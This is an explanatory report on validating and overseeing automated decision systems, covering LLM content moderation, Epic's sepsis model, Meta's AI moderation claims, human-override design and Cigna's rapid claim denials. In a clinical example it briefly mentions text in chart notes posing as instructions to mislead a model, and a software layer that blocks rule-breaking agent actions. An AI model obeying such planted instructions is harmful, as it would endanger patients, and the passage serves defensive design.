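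Meta removed the slur and the photograph of the couple soon after they appeared, but nobody reviewed the threats until the journalist complained to Meta employees she knew. They escalated her complaint twice. The first time, Meta removed the sexual insult and gave the account a strike, a mark that counts towards penalties. The second time, it found the two bullseye posts and disabled the account. The Board concluded that a user without such connections would have had no recourse. It also thought the delay was unfair to the account holder, who might have changed his behaviour if Meta had responded sooner. That seems doubtful, because Meta had already restricted him ten times.

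Meta can permanently ban an account for reaching a strike limit, which this one was approaching, or for a single "egregious" violation. One Meta page put a 30-day restriction on creating content at five strikes, and another put it at ten. The Board found no clear framework for egregious violations. Reviewers weighed factors such as "user behavior and recent activity", which could lead two of them to opposite results. Board member Michael McConnell adds in his commentary, *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, that users could not tell an egregious violation from a merely "severe" one, which earns a heavier strike.

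The penalties also had a gap. Meta told the Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. It stops them from broadcasting live for a while, and the next step is a permanent ban. Only accounts with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live, and many never do. This user lost the feature for 30 days seven times and could still post pictures each time. The Board suggested making such accounts read-only for a fixed period.

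The Board nevertheless upheld the ban and the removal of all five posts, because the threats were credible and severe. As the case was a pilot, it made no formal recommendations and offered principles to the whole industry:

- Companies should publish clear, complete rules on bans, including the thresholds and several levels of penalty.
- Users should get detailed reasons, including any part that automation or a government request played.
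- Platforms should share information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence.
- Appeals should be fair and effective, and human review should give priority to borderline cases.
- Companies should publish detailed figures on the accounts they disable.

These principles are sensible, but they don't list specific changes that outsiders could check Meta against. They also bear directly on Plan A. More than 750 public comments came in amid a wider wave of account bans, and many were from users who said Meta had wrongly banned them for child sexual exploitation.

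### When the policy becomes the model's instructions

A reviewer who doesn't know what "egregious" means can ask a colleague, but a language model will usually return a verdict anyway. This matters more now that platforms can put the policy itself into a large language model's prompt, the text that tells the model what to do, and ask for a verdict on each post. Older classifiers learn the policy only through labelled examples. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-as-Prompt*, a paper from Spotify, that when the policy is in the prompt, staff can change enforcement by editing the text, without new labels or retraining. This means that careless edits also take effect quickly.

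The Spotify team tested how much a policy's wording matters. Moderators had labelled 2,115 playlist requests under categories such as hate, self-harm and sexual content, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted the same requests using differently written versions of one policy. A version with bullet points and sections gave the highest accuracy, and a wordy one gave the lowest. Two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one with tighter phrasing, were almost equally accurate, at 78.90% and 78.97%, but led to different decisions on some requests. On a platform that worked this way, a change in the policy's punctuation could cause a user's post to be removed, and the overall accuracy figure would not show this.

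Average accuracy rose when the team lengthened the policy with facts and examples, though unevenly across the categories. A drafter should therefore add examples and cut padding. The experiment used one small model on short texts, and newer models may give more consistent verdicts. A deployer can check this by running several rewordings of its policy on the same test cases and counting the verdicts that change. Palla and colleagues recommend a similar check.

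Better definitions may also help less than a drafter hopes. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) audited four general-purpose language models and four systems built for moderation. The tests used three slurs, which appeared sometimes as attacks and sometimes as words used with pride by members of the group that had reclaimed them. Only the systems that took their policy from the prompt responded to steering, and even in those systems, explicit definitions changed how the models justified decisions more than how they made them.

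That result is a reason not to treat a model's explanation as proof that it followed the policy. In the tests for *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), researchers asked each model, after its verdict, for a short explanation and exact quotations from the relevant policy text. Such quotations help a reviewer find the clause at issue, but the model chooses them after it has decided, so they can't establish that the clause determined the outcome. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) concludes more broadly that moderation also needs deliberation, appeals and interpretation of a community's values, all of which people have to supply.

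Prompts also make it unclear who may change the policy. An engineer may consider reformatting a prompt routine, but it could change the system's verdicts. Palla and colleagues propose a "prompt genealogy", a record of every change and the reason for it, though they worry that documenting each small edit would be a burden. Their punctuation result is a good reason to accept that burden. Version-control software records the edits automatically, so the extra work is mostly signing off on each change and rerunning the test cases.

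### Rules that software enforces

Since a model can receive an instruction and not follow it, a deployer may want a separate program to check what the model does. Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, propose specifications that such a program can enforce. One of their examples is an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about a patient's chart and may suggest doses. Its specification, written almost like computer code, has three main rules:

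- Every suggested dose must cite an approved pharmacology collection, in a version from the last quarter of 2025 or later.
- Information about one patient must never appear in a session about another.
- Before suggesting a dose, the system checks the patient's allergies and current medicines for known conflicts. If it finds one, it blocks the suggestion and sends the case to a high-severity queue.

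The specification also warns that text in the chart notes might look like an instruction and mislead the model, and the rules must hold even then. A clinical safety committee has authority over the document. The medical director and the head of information security must both sign before a new version goes live, and the hospital keeps the records for seven years.

In the proposed design, one program checks the rules for contradictions and translates them into a form a computer can run. A second program sits between the model and its tools and lets an action through only if it follows the rules. It logs each decision with the version number of the specification. After an accident, an investigator could tell whether a rule allowed the action or no rule covered it.

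The dosing example also shows how little these rules can check. The program can confirm that a suggestion has a citation, but the rule doesn't require the cited page to support the dose, so a tenfold overdose with a real citation could pass. The allergy check can miss a conflict if a faulty note-taking tool has left the allergy list incomplete. Doctors also sometimes prescribe a drug despite a known conflict because the alternatives are worse, and the example doesn't specify who reads the queue or how quickly. It has no maximum dose, no exclusions for patients such as newborns, and no penalty for wrongly blocking a suggestion.

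Kumar and Jha report no measured results and don't claim to have shown that the approach works. Their prototype handles software agents that load data into warehouses, a field where engineers already have precise rules. A hospital can still copy the named authority, the two signatures and the version numbers without any new software. Plan A's engineers could also write hard checks for some of its clauses, such as the ban on suspensions when no specialist is on shift, but not for whether a photograph is sexual.

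### Fixed rules and discretion

That question needs judgement. The Oversight Board warns that too much prescription can lead to a "robotic analysis" that misses signs of harm, while too much discretion can lead reviewers to different outcomes on the same information. It wants Meta to adopt a more detailed framework that still leaves reviewers room to consider context. It suggests that the lack of specific guidance may explain why Meta failed to act on the threats against the journalist.

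The Board's explanation is probably incomplete. Meta's policy already defined threats to include images that call for violence, and a bullseye over a face fits that definition well. For a long time no one reviewed the posts, so a better framework would have helped only once someone did. A specification therefore has to cover how a case reaches a reviewer as well as what the reviewer should conclude.

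Fixed rules also help the person affected, who can read them in advance and show that the platform broke them. Discretion is valuable when a reviewer can notice what the drafter did not foresee, and a superior can hold her accountable by asking for her reasons. When a clause in a prompt is vague, there is no such reviewer. The model will apply some reading of the clause, possibly one that depends on punctuation, and nobody at the platform will have chosen it. It is safer to let the system act alone only where the drafters can state the rule or clarify it with examples, and to leave the rest to named reviewers who write down their reasons. This is slower and more expensive, and in Plan A it would leave some offenders active for longer.

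A platform may also be tempted to rewrite its policy until the model can handle all of it. Palla and colleagues warn that policy staff may come to prefer simple, rigid rules because language models process them well, even where the subject calls for context. The platform could then report very consistent enforcement even though its policy had become worse. The reviewers' written reasons are a better basis for extending the rules. If Plan A's specialists keep clearing photographs of births for the same reason, the head of policy can add that reason and an example to the next version. If they keep disagreeing about one kind of case, the definition needs revising before anyone trains another model on it.

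## Documenting what the system has been validated for

A specification sets out what Plan A's model should do, but only testing can establish whether the model does it. Suppose the engineering lead in this invented plan reports that the model catches 90% of violating accounts and wrongly flags just 0.01% of innocent ones. Both figures sound excellent. But the platform scans 100 million accounts a month and only 10,000 of them violate the rule, so a month's results would look like this:

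| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating accounts | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Innocent accounts | 9,999 | 99,980,001 | 99,990,000 |
| All accounts | 18,999 | 99,981,001 | 100,000,000 |

Of the 18,999 flagged accounts, 9,000 break the rule and 9,999 do not, so precision is about 47%. Under Plan A's specification, one wrongful suspension is as bad as leaving nine offenders active until review. If the platform suspended every flagged account, the 9,999 wrongful suspensions would do as much harm as leaving about 90,000 offenders active, and it would stop only 9,000. To reach 90% precision without missing more offenders, the model could flag at most 1,000 innocent accounts a month, a false positive rate of 0.001%. Until it does, the platform can send the flags to specialists but shouldn't let the model suspend anyone.

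If only 5,000 accounts violated the rule, precision would fall to 31% even though the engineering lead's two figures stayed the same.

### What the statement records

A validation statement is a short document that lists the conditions under which the system's performance was tested. The technical owner and the clinical or policy owner both sign it. The deployer must test the system again before using it under other conditions.

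The statement needs nine entries. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to fill in all of them for a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to hospitals, makes the model. The researchers ran it in a silent trial at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States.

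| Entry | Sepsis model at Mass General Brigham | Plan A (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults, including those whom the emergency department sent home | Accounts of adults |
| Site | Two academic, five community and two small rural hospitals | The main app in the UK and Ireland |
| Language | Not relevant, because the model reads coded data | English |
| Content type | Vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses, drugs, nursing assessments | Posts and images, but not private messages |
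| Version | Epic's version 2, trained on the group's own records from 2023 | Model 1.0 with specification 1.0 |
| Threshold | Several, including a score of 9 out of 100 | A probability of 90% |
| Workflow | Clinicians did not see the scores | The model suspends nobody |
| Comparison | Three definitions of sepsis, and the time at which staff first ordered tests or treatment | The judgement of two specialists who work separately |
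| Date | 17 March to 31 August 2024 | September 2026 |

The comparison entry covers the standard for judging whether an output was right and the existing practice the system has to improve on.

Changing one entry can greatly change the results. Researchers usually summarise a model like this with its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Random scoring would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. The AUROC was 0.89 across all 198,494 hospital visits in the trial. But about two-thirds of those visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and very few of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was only 0.75. A hospital that wants alerts for admitted patients should plan with the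 lower figure.

Measured performance also depended on how sepsis was defined. Dutta and colleagues counted 5,832 cases under the definition most common in research and 2,366 under one based on US hospital quality reporting. At thresholds that balanced missed cases against false alarms, precision was 11.4% under the first and 6.8% under the second. Yet the AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common the condition is, was higher under the second, at 0.94. A vendor could therefore truthfully quote the higher AUROC for the definition under which a larger share of alerts would be false.

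A score of 60 in this model also didn't mean a 60% risk, so the statement should say whether the scores are calibrated.

### The Epic sepsis model, 2018 to 2026

Hundreds of US hospitals installed the first version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018, before outsiders had published a test of it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) later reviewed the scores the model had given 27,697 patients during 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

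Epic's sepsis prediction model had an AUROC of 0.63 at Michigan Medicine. Epic's own documents had given a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the threshold Michigan used, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays (18%) and missed 1,709 sepsis cases, for a recall of 33% and a precision of 12%. Many of the correct alerts were of little use because doctors were already treating the patient. Only 183 alerts, about one in 38, identified a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

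One of the Michigan researchers said in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had not necessarily misreported its results. He explained that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Another problem was that the first version used antibiotic orders as an input, and these usually mean that a doctor already suspects an infection. Dutta and colleagues describe a later test in which other researchers found that the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they counted only the predictions made before treatment began.

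The Michigan results come from a single health system and don't show how the model performed elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across several outside tests. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found the same pattern for Epic's prediction tools more generally, with results that were highly variable and lower than Epic's own. A hospital had no way to know how well the first version worked on its own patients without testing it.

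In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can train further on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

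| Health system | Share of visits with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold for 60% recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version outperformed the first at every site. It still produced many false alarms, and a hospital could not have copied another's settings. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but lower precision than Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

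The recall figure also leaves some patients out. The model isn't reliable in the first hour of care without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a result came back. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases. A validation statement that gave only the 60% figure would mislead an emergency doctor.

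Another difficulty is that the four systems tested the model while its alerts were live. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the researchers identified sepsis partly from those orders, so some alerts could have been counted as correct because of the orders they prompted. Sepsis rates at the four sites did not change noticeably after the switch, which is reassuring. The silent trial at Mass General Brigham avoided this problem and found a precision of 20% at the same recall, within the range of the four sites, so the live alerts probably inflated precision only slightly, if at all.

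None of this shows that the alerts save lives. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests a benefit from Epic's model, a before-and-after comparison in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44%. They consider the study prone to bias, partly because it identified patients by billing codes and may have included milder cases once staff became more alert to sepsis. A hospital can currently claim to have validated version 2 for detecting sepsis, but not for reducing deaths. It should also check which version it has, because in August 2025 Epic counted 95 organisations using version 2 and more than 100 still using version 1.

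### From the vendor's figures to a silent trial

The owners should start with the vendor's documents, using them to fill in the nine entries and marking every difference from their own plan. The Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI, a clinician-led group that includes industry, advise hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and looked for bias. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, add that a hospital should ask whether the vendor will adjust or test the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a chapter of advice for academic medical centres, recommends first demanding a model card, a standard summary of a tool's intended population, limits and performance in different groups. A vendor that can't fill in the part about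 groups probably doesn't know how the tool performs in them.

Next, the deployer should test the system on its own past cases, which should be more recent than any training data. Mass General Brigham trained its copy of the model on visits from January to May 2023 and tested it on visits from 2024. The deployer should write down what results it would accept before seeing any, because a team that has spent a year on a project can find reasons to accept almost any result. It should also check the labels by hand. Dutta and colleagues read a random 35 patient records to confirm that their database searches identified sepsis correctly.

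Unlike past data, a silent trial can show how the system will behave in daily work, where laboratory results arrive late and staff leave fields empty. It also gives a realistic count of alerts per shift, which the hospital needs to plan its reviewers' workload, and it can't change anyone's treatment. For a large language model that drafts notes or answers questions, *Evaluation and Monitoring* also recommends red-teaming, in which experts deliberately try to provoke harmful output. Red-teaming can expose errors that an AUROC wouldn't reveal, such as an invented allergy.

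In Plan A, a fully silent trial would be indefensible, because the model would identify people who abuse children while the platform did nothing. Two specialists outside the normal review team could judge each flagged account within hours and pass confirmed offenders to the usual enforcement staff. The model still would not suspend anyone, and the platform would learn how precise the model's flags were.

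Recall is harder to measure. A hospital patient's record will usually show later whether sepsis developed, so researchers can count the cases the model missed, but the offenders Plan A misses stay hidden. If the model caught 90% of offenders, the remaining 1,000 would be spread among almost 100 million unflagged accounts, and specialists checking 100,000 of those accounts at random would expect to find one. The platform can instead test the model on offenders whom users, police or investigators found by other means. The model may catch these people more easily than offenders nobody has reported, so the statement should describe the 90% as recall among known offenders.

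Averages can also hide poor performance in small groups. Suppose 50,000 of Plan A's accounts use a particular language. At the same base rate, about five of them violate the rule each month. A model that catches only 60% of violators would still find all five about one month in 13, so a perfect month doesn't show that the model works well for this group. The platform would need 20 months to collect 100 cases.

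False flags in a small language are just as hard to notice in the totals. At the average rate, the model would wrongly flag about five innocent users of that language a month. If its false-positive rate there were ten times higher, it would wrongly flag about 50, and precision in the language would drop to about 8%, while overall precision would still be 47%. This part of the problem is easier to solve because specialists who read the language need to check only the flagged accounts, and they would notice 50 wrong flags within weeks.

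Even very large medical trials can have few cases in some subgroups. Among almost 200,000 visits, Dutta and colleagues had 36 sepsis cases in patients recorded as multiracial or in one of the smallest racial groups, and 102 at the two small rural hospitals. By the quality-reporting definition, the rural hospitals had only 19. The AUROC there was 0.97, but a summary measure of precision across all thresholds could plausibly have been from 0.04 to 0.24. The statement should therefore give the number of true cases beside every subgroup result.

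If testing leaves it unclear whether the system works in some situation, the written statement excludes that situation and specifies what to do instead. Plan A's specification already does this for untested languages. A hospital could likewise exclude the first hour of care from its sepsis alert and keep its existing checks for those patients. The technical owner has to build each exclusion into the software or the staff rota, because writing it in the statement won't protect anyone by itself.

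### Meta's claim to beat human reviewers

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps over the next few years, once they consistently performed better than its current methods. That condition is sensible, but its value depends on the tests. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which relays a Financial Times report, Meta says that in tests since March its language models made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations. By then, the models had taken over roughly half of human moderation requests, and Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

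The announcement and The Decoder's report contain only part of what a validation statement would need:

| Entry | Published | Not given |
|---|---|---|
| Language | The systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online; earlier ones covered about 80 languages | Accuracy in any single language |
| Content type | For adult sexual solicitation, twice as many violations found and over 60% fewer mistakes than review teams | Which policies the 13% and 10% cover |
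| Comparison | Human reviewers | The reviewers' own error rate, their training and time per case, and who decided which answers were right |
| Version | Google's Gemini, and later Meta's Muse Spark | Which model produced the 13% |
| Size of test | Nothing | The number of posts, and of true violations among them |

Without the reviewers' error rate, nobody can tell how often the models are wrong. Making 13% fewer errors than the reviewers would mean getting about 17% of decisions wrong if the reviewers got 20% wrong, but about 0.9% if they got 1% wrong.

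Results can also get much worse for some users even when the average improves. Suppose 95% of the test posts were in major languages, where errors fell by 20%, and reviewers had been equally accurate in all languages. Errors in the other languages could then have more than doubled, and total errors would still have fallen by 13%. The claim about 98% of people online doesn't rule this out, since it describes which languages the systems can process and not how well.

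It is also unclear who labeled the test data. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, the training data included human reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If ordinary reviewers also supplied the test's correct answers, the test would measure how well the models imitate people, and the models could hardly have outperformed the reviewers. Meta presumably used a more expert panel, but it should publish who sat on it and how often the members disagreed.

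The claim has also become broader. WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* quotes Meta as writing in 2025 that language models were starting to outperform people "for select policy areas". Employees have complained that the models still remove harmless posts and that there is too little oversight for such a fast rollout. Their complaints are weak evidence about error rates. Meta could answer them by publishing its results for each language and policy.

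Meta's regular figures don't fill the gap either. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter, and presents this as a measure of precision. But precision is the share of removals that were correct, so it also depends on how much Meta removed. At a rate just under 0.1%, about a tenth of removals would be mistakes if Meta removed 1% of posts, and about half would be if it removed 0.2%. With hundreds of billions of posts, that rate would also mean hundreds of millions of wrongful removals.

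Meta reported that its rate of mistakes held steady in the last quarter of 2025, except for a very brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives. According to the same page, measured nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% of views after Meta changed how it trained the reviewers who label the samples. Meta now plans to use AI to help with such measurements. Unless it runs the old and new methods side by side for a while, readers won't be able to tell a change on the platform from a change in the measurement method.

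### When the model changes

The Decoder reports that Meta had been using Gemini for moderation and recently told staff to switch to Muse Spark. Changing punctuation altered some decisions in Spotify's experiment, and replacing the model is a much bigger change. If Meta obtained its 13% with Gemini, the figure is not evidence about the system that now judges users' posts. The new model may well be better, but Meta would have to test it to find out.

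The deployer should decide in advance which changes reopen validation and how much work each requires:

| Change | Minimum new test |
|---|---|
| New model or new version | All saved test cases, then a silent run beside the old system |
| New threshold | Recalculate precision and recall from stored scores |
| Edited policy or prompt | All saved test cases, with a count of the decisions that change |
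| New language, ward or type of content | Local test and silent trial for that part |
| New source of data, such as different laboratory equipment | Comparison of old and new inputs, then a short silent run |

To compare two models, an organisation can keep using the old one for decisions while the new one scores the same cases without affecting the outcome. Specialists then judge only the cases on which the models disagree. When the models agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those cases can't affect which has fewer errors. If the models disagree on one case in 1,000, specialists judge only 1,000 cases out of a million. This method won't find mistakes that both models make, so specialists should also check a sample of the cases on which the models agree.

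Thresholds need particular care because the same score may mean something different in a new version. Michigan's alert for the first Epic model fired at a score of 6 and flagged 18% of stays. In Mass General Brigham's trial of the second version, 21% of visits reached a score of 9. A hospital that updated the software but kept the old threshold of 6 could therefore expect alerts on more than 21% of visits.

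Vendors also change products on their own initiative. For AI that counts as a medical device, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes. *Evaluation and Monitoring* explains that the plan must specify details such as retraining triggers and minimum performance. A hospital should ask for this plan and match its own retests to it. Performance can also decline without any change to the software, and only monitoring after launch will catch that.

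### American practice and the small hospital

Many US hospitals use AI that they haven't tested on their own patients. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen) cites research published in 2025, which found that 61% of hospitals using AI had checked its accuracy locally and 44% had checked it for bias. Those shares may have risen since. In both figures, a hospital counts as having tested its AI whether it ran a six-month silent trial or took a quick look at old records.

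The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI call for validation on local patient data and workflows before deployment. Their guidance is voluntary, and the Joint Commission hadn't made it part of accreditation when Palmieri and colleagues wrote in December 2025. They still expect the guidance to matter in court, because judges deciding whether a hospital took reasonable care may look to guidance from reputable bodies.

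Federal agencies do less of this work than a hospital might assume. The FDA has chosen to focus its enforcement on AI that operates without a physician's involvement, which leaves hospitals to judge many tools that advise doctors. Its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives was still a draft in early 2025, and that September it asked for public comment on how to measure the devices' performance in real-world use. However, a 2024 civil rights rule from the federal health department requires hospitals to identify and reduce discrimination in their use of clinical decision support, according to *Evaluation and Monitoring*. A hospital that has never tested for bias would probably struggle to show that it complies.

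Palmieri and colleagues object that small hospitals can't do all this. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and many lack the money and expertise for an independent audit. They also ask why thousands of hospitals should repeat the same work. Hospitals don't re-examine every doctor, because they can rely on state licensing. The Coalition for Health AI proposed a network of private laboratories to vet algorithms in a similar way. The Biden administration favoured the approach, but the Trump administration opposes it. Critics fear that a coalition with so many industry members would entrench the dominant vendors.

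Central testing would save a great deal of effort, especially in weeding out poor products, but it can't replace local testing. The comparison with doctors is weaker than it looks, because a licensed doctor is the same person in every hospital, while Epic's second sepsis model is trained on each hospital's records and differs slightly between them. A central laboratory would have tested none of those local versions, and it couldn't have told Michigan and Emory that one needed a threshold of 14 and the other 37.

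The local part of the work is also smaller than the objection implies. The two rural hospitals in Mass General Brigham's trial together had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months, so one such hospital might see about 110 in a year. If it ran the model on a year of past records and measured a recall of 60%, the true figure would probably lie between about 51% and 69%. This estimate is rough, but precise enough to detect a recall of 33%. A nurse or doctor who read 100 flagged records at ten minutes each would need about 17 hours to estimate precision. The hospital would need technical help to run the model on old records, and it can make that help a condition of purchase.

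The objection is much stronger for testing for bias. A hospital with 110 sepsis cases a year may have only three or four in a minority group, too few for a reliable result. Small hospitals would have to pool their cases through a regional network, a university partner or the vendor, using the same definition of sepsis and the same version of the model. Until the pooled results arrive, the statement should record the group as untested, and staff should keep screening those patients as they did before the hospital bought the software.

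## Making human override work

Based on its test results, Plan A would leave people to catch 9,999 wrong flags a month. Requiring a human to review every decision does not guarantee that errors are caught. A reviewer looked at the swimming coach's account for less than a minute and agreed with the score. A reviewer's ability to change the outcome depends on when she sees the case, how long she has, and what happens to her if she disagrees with the software.

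### Three designs for human control

Deployment plans often include a "human in the loop", a phrase that covers three designs. The quickest way to tell which design a plan uses is to ask what happens when the person does nothing.

| Design | If the person does nothing | Where it fits | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person may override | The system's action stands | Delay is dangerous, and staff can undo the action quickly | Temporary block on a hijacked account; alarm that calls a nurse |
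| A person must approve first | Nothing happens | The action is severe or hard to reverse, and staff can handle the volume | Permanent ban; report to the police; change of drug dose |
| A person samples cases afterwards | The action stands, and probably nobody ever looks at it | The action is mild and reversible, and there are too many cases to review | Removal of spam; sorting of routine messages |

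*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) distinguishes a power to override, which lets people correct errors, from a requirement to approve, which stops an action from happening without them. The two are easy to confuse when drafting a rule. Seck proposes software that sorts cases into four tiers. It completes "auto" and "spot check" cases by itself and suspends "gate" and "hold" cases until a person decides. The idea of combining override and approval in one system is useful, but Seck tested the software on only 11 insurance appeals, too few to establish how well it identifies the cases that need a person.

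In Plan A, severity, reversibility and volume conflict. A wrongful suspension is severe, but waiting is dangerous and 19,000 flags a month is a heavy load. The specification partly resolves this by setting different rules for different actions. A person must approve permanent bans and reports to the authorities, while a specialist may override a temporary suspension. Until the model reaches 90% precision, a specialist must also approve temporary suspensions.

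Sampling helps the system's owner learn about errors but does little for the people they affect. Suppose a platform checks 400 random removals out of a million and finds that 20 were wrong. It can infer that probably between 30,000 and 70,000 of the million were wrong, but it has corrected only the 20 it found, and the other affected users have to appeal.

Human override also requires someone to use it. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Tanzania, where radiologists are scarce. The software appeals mainly because it works without trained readers, so a patient may receive a result that no clinician has checked. That may be better than leaving the X-ray unread, but a plan shouldn't describe it as human oversight.

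### How many reviewers Plan A needs

Plan A's model flags 18,999 accounts a month. Reviewing them at ten minutes each takes about 3,170 hours. If a full-time reviewer spends 130 hours a month on cases and the rest of their time on training, breaks and leave, the platform needs about 24 reviewers. The ten-minute figure is an assumption, which the head of child-safety policy should check by timing specialists on real cases.

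Monthly averages also hide busy evenings. About 26 flags arrive per hour, and the five reviewers on shift can clear 30 between them. If flags arrive at double the usual rate for five hours on a Saturday, 110 accounts will be left waiting. At the usual rate, the same reviewers can clear only four extra cases an hour, so the backlog would take them more than a day. If a person must approve first, any offender in that queue stays active during the wait.

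The finance director can make any budget look sufficient by cutting the minutes reviewers spend on each flag. With six reviewers, each flag gets about two and a half minutes. The plan should fix the time per case, so that if there are too few reviewers, the head of policy must either ask for more staff or raise the threshold for flagging and accept responsibility in writing for the offenders the model will then miss.

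### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

In 2021, a blood test confirmed that a man in Maryland had a vitamin D deficiency. His insurer, Cigna, sent him a letter signed by one of its doctors, refusing to pay the $350 bill on the grounds that the test was not "medically necessary". ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that this doctor had denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through the system used to deny the blood test, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

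The system, PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), checks each claim against Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses for each test or treatment. If a claim doesn't match, the system sends it to a doctor for denial. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed these denials in batches without opening the patient's file, and one said that 50 took ten seconds. A monthly scorecard recorded how many cases each doctor had handled. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims than to review them. Reviewing 300,000 claims would take 50,000 hours at ten minutes each, compared with 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each.

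Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx was created to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody is denied care because reviews happen after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in a lawsuit by patients in California, Cigna argues that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. It says its medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial, and can be quick because the policies already reflect the medical evidence. Cigna (2025) has also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

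This reply is partly right. Comparing two codes takes little time, and if a policy really covers a test only for certain diagnoses, software can apply that rule without a doctor. But deciding that a test was unnecessary for a particular patient is a medical judgement, and a doctor's signature implies that someone made that judgement. In the Maryland case, an independent doctor who read the patient's record concluded that the test was justified, and Cigna paid.

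The court has not yet decided whether the reviews were adequate. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the patients' main claim, which sought benefits under their health plans, and removed three of the six named plaintiffs. He let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition continue because Cigna itself requires a human doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The stipulation also mentions a parallel case in Connecticut. Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked on 30 October to represent a class of 3 million people.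 A deployer that promises human review may therefore have to prove years later that the review took place.

### Conditions for a real override

At the pace reported for PxDx, one person could clear a month of Plan A's flags in one working day, and the plan could still truthfully say that a human had approved every suspension. The conditions below make such rapid approval harder.

| Condition | Sign that it is missing | Plan A (invented) |
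|---|---|---|
| Enough time | People decide faster than they could read the case | Ten minutes on average; the shift leader investigates any run of decisions under one minute |
| Evidence in view | The reviewer sees only a score and a summary | The flagged posts in full, their captions and the account's recent history |
| Competence | The reviewer can't name the system's common mistakes | A test on decided cases, including family and sports photographs |
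| Authority without penalty | Managers reward speed or agreement with the model | No target for either; a reviewer may reject any flag without a supervisor's consent |
| Working fallback | Nobody knows what to do without the system | User reports go to the same specialists |
| Count of overrides | Nobody knows how often people disagree with the system | Monthly figures for each reviewer and type of content |

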